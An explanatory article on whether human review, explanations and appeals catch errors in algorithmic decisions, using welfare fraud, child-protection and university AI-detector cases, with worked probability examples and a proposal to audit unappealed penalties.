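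In some experiments, people reject correct advice more often than they follow incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public and found this pattern in both groups. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people given a reason to worry about how they came across overrode advice they knew to be 85 per cent accurate in favour of their own answers, which were right about 25 per cent of the time.

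Reviewers can also disagree with a system often and still fail to correct its faults. In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. They followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whichever system it came from, so they rejected discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice. The fair system reduced gender bias but didn't remove it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission unit that published the results. Fixing the model therefore reduced bias that human review had failed to correct.

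### Does oversight give bad systems an excuse?

Policies on government algorithms often require a human to oversee each decision. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 from evidence of this kind that people mostly can't do what those policies ask of them. The requirement still lets an agency adopt a model it couldn't otherwise justify and answer any criticism by pointing out that a human decides. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote Green's charge that such policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms".

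Human sign-off also shifts blame onto the reviewer. Suppose a caseworker has to review 80 flagged files in an eight-hour day, or one every six minutes. If she confirms a wrong flag, the file names her but not the manager who bought the model and set her workload. Some writers call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human review. The public or its representatives would then have a say in whether to go ahead.

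Human review can work. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a US child-protection agency, where teams of about five social workers have minutes to decide which reported families to visit. In a randomly chosen share of the 4,681 cases, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions and were free to ignore it. When the score was available, children later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated no more families than before.

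The teams didn't simply visit the families with high scores. Their notes suggest that having the score let them spend less time searching a family's history and more time on what the caller had just reported, which the model didn't use. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the tool also did better than the tool would have done alone, though they couldn't test this directly because it was illegal for an algorithm to decide by itself.

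This is strong evidence that people and a model can do better together, but the teams were choosing whom to visit, not deciding whether an accusation was true. They also had advantages that many reviewers lack: separate information, colleagues to argue with, and no default decision that took effect unless they objected.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to change the outcome, know when and how to do so, have enough self-control to act on that knowledge, and want to prevent the harm. A caseworker who knows she should phone the landlord may still not do it, because she is tired or because she has a savings target and would rather not hear what he says. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds practical constraints, such as how much effort an intervention takes, how often reviewers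 have to intervene, and whether responsibilities are clear when several people share the job.

More time probably helps, within limits. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer caught more wrong suggestions but also rejected more correct ones. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data-protection regulator, reports that people with very little time tend to follow the algorithm closely. But a caseworker given six extra minutes with the same file may only look longer at the new bank account and the shared address that produced the score, and she would do better to use the time to phone the landlord.

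Reviewers also need to be able to reject the system's output in practice. Barot points out that if an institution treats the algorithm as responsible for a decision, the person who departs from it takes a personal risk. If a caseworker clears a fraudster, everyone can see that she overruled a score of 90 per cent, but if she confirms a flag against an honest tenant who never complains, nobody may find out. Managers can reduce this imbalance by requiring reasons for confirming a flag as well as for rejecting one, and by not ranking staff on how many frauds they confirm.

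An agency can then test its reviewers by slipping cases with known answers into their work. Suppose it gives a reviewer 100 flagged claims, 50 of which thorough investigation has shown to be honest and 50 fraudulent. She isn't told which are which. If she confirms the flag on 45 of the fraudulent claims and 10 of the honest ones, she is performing like the first reviewer in the table. If she confirms it on 40 of each, her review adds no information about which claims are fraudulent. Airport security managers have long tested baggage screeners with images of fake weapons for the same reason.

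An agency that did all this would mostly meet Green's demand for evidence. The remaining dispute is about what to assume until that evidence exists, and Green seems right about that. Given how often reviewers fail in experiments, an agency that hasn't measured its reviewers' error rates shouldn't count their approval as corroboration.

### Why an explanation isn't enough for an appeal

Internal review often happens without the accused person, who may have the best evidence. They can present it on appeal, but they need to know what would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual kinds of explanation of a model's output can't provide this information, although many researchers have hoped they would.

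Suppose software flags a student's essay as written by a chatbot, and she is told that it would have passed the essay if her sentences had varied slightly more in length. This is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change that would have reversed the result. The student objects, reasonably, that two nearly identical essays should get the same verdict. Even if she is right, this shows only that the software misjudged one of the two, and its mistake may have been passing the other essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other common types of explanation. At best, an explanation that conflicts with common sense shows that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case, which is true of most models.

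She could overturn the accusation by showing that the software had used incorrect data, such as someone else's essay, or by producing evidence it had not taken into account. She could also show that equally accurate models give different results for her essay. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, including the random numbers that training starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but differ on individual cases. Suppose that 70 out of 100 such models flag her essay and 30 pass it. Whichever result is the correct reading of the data, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked arbitrarily from the hundred had at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her essay.

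That is a good reason to doubt the flag, but agreement would be much weaker evidence against her. All 100 models learned from the same data, so they could all mistake the same style of honest writing for a chatbot's.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, makes a similar case from court records. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 can't check the score or try alternatives. Stewart wants people to be able to submit altered inputs and see whether the result changes, which wouldn't require the company to reveal its code. For example, an applicant could find out whether a lender's software would have accepted her with a different postcode. A fraudster could use the same access to learn to beat a fraud model, so for high-risk systems Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests.

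Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 19 countries. Among those that had finished, people with no access to evidence about the system won 1 of 11, while those with full or partial access won 101 of 109. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, since lawyers prefer clients with evidence. The coding may also exaggerate the gap. Stewart coded every case alone and settled borderline ones by whether the person could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that tend to have better cases anyway. The figures therefore don't show that 93 per cent of complaints would succeed if more people had access.

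People with evidence of an error also need somewhere to take it. Stewart notes that an appeal can fail because no forum exists, because the forum has no clear standards, or because nobody corrects the record after a successful appeal.

### Accused by an AI detector

Universities offer a good test of whether review and appeal catch errors, because a detector's score often starts the case. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used, added an AI-text detector in 2023. It said the false positive rate was below 1 per cent for documents the detector judged to be at least 20 per cent machine-written. Vanderbilt University switched the detector off that August. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so even a 1 per cent rate could have meant about 750 false flags.

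Other detectors did far worse on some students. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English-language test. On average, the detectors attributed about 61 per cent of these essays to AI, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The test essays were short, Turnitin's detector wasn't among the seven, and the best detectors have since improved a great deal. But a student facing a disciplinary panel needs to know how well the detector used on her work does on writing like hers, and she can't learn that from a single figure for all writers.

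Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, 100 of which a chatbot wrote, and a detector catches 85 of those. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 900 honest essays, it makes nine false flags, and about 90 per cent of its flags are correct. If the students have all learned a very formal kind of English and the detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of their honest essays, it makes 90 false flags, and only 49 per cent of its flags are correct, even though both groups would see the same report.

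When a detector flags an essay as AI-written, the usual reviewer is the lecturer who set it. If she rereads the essay and finds the prose suspiciously smooth, she has added very little evidence, because smooth prose is probably what triggered the detector. Detectives make the same mistake when they confirm a face match by looking at the photographs again. The lecturer could instead check whether the references exist, or ask the student to explain the argument without notes.

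The student can offer what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, such as early drafts, handwritten notes or a version history that shows the text taking shape. Suppose 80 per cent of honest students can produce a convincing version history, and 10 per cent of those who used a chatbot can fake one. For a student from the second group, producing one lowers the probability that she cheated from 49 per cent to about 11 per cent. Failing to produce one raises it to about 81 per cent, which is still weak grounds for expelling anybody. An honest student may lack a version history because she wrote in a program that doesn't keep one, so a university that expects this evidence should tell students before they start writing.

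Australian Catholic University seems to have asked students for evidence after accusing them. According to the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, the university recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent related to AI. The university disputed the total but said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. Students described having to hand over notes and internet search histories to clear themselves, and some waited months. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

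Outside bodies have begun to overturn university decisions about students' use of AI. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, published a set of AI cases in July 2025, including some in which it had sided with the student. In early 2026 a New York judge threw out Adelphi University's finding that a student had used AI to write an essay, and ordered it to clear his record. He had already lost his university appeal, so he got this result only because his family could pay for a lawsuit.

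*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance* includes a scale for the quality of appeals that fits universities as well as welfare agencies. An appeal scores 0 if it exists only on paper and 1 if the burden and cost fall on the person appealing. It scores 2 if it works and the institution suspends the sanction during the appeal, and 3 if the institution also bears the cost of its errors. An appeal in which a student has to prove her innocence while the university withholds her degree would score at most 1.

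### The people who never appeal

Suppose a university penalises 1,000 students for using AI. Forty of them appeal and 20 win. The university has reversed only 2 per cent of its decisions, but that figure depends on who appealed. An honest student may not appeal because she deleted her drafts or missed a ten-day deadline. She may also accept a warning so that she can graduate on time or avoid the risk of a heavier penalty. Students who did cheat also have good reason not to appeal. The 960 unappealed decisions could therefore contain hundreds of mistakes or none.

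The university could estimate how many of the 960 unappealed cases were wrongly decided by properly investigating 200 of them, chosen at random. If the auditors concluded that 30 of the 200 were wrong, or 15 per cent, the best estimate would be 144 of the 960. Adding the 20 successful appeals gives about 164 wrongful penalties, roughly eight times as many as the appeals revealed. Allowing for sampling error, the true share among the unappealed cases would probably be between 10 and 20 per cent. If the auditors found no errors in the sample, the university could be fairly confident that the share was below 1.5 per cent, and would have much better grounds for saying that few people appeal because few have reason to.

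Auditors who put the essays through the same detector will repeat its mistakes, so they need to talk to the students and look at drafts, ideally without knowing what the first panel concluded. They often won't be able to establish whether a student cheated, but they can still record whether the evidence was good enough to justify the penalty. They should report unresolved cases separately instead of counting the original decisions as correct. They should also start within weeks, before students delete their files.

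Michigan learned how often MiDAS was wrong by reviewing its automated findings, including those that nobody had appealed. If a university's audit finds that most of the 30 wrongly penalised students were writing in a second language, the university should clear those 30 and reopen every similar case that rests on the detector, without waiting for the students to ask.
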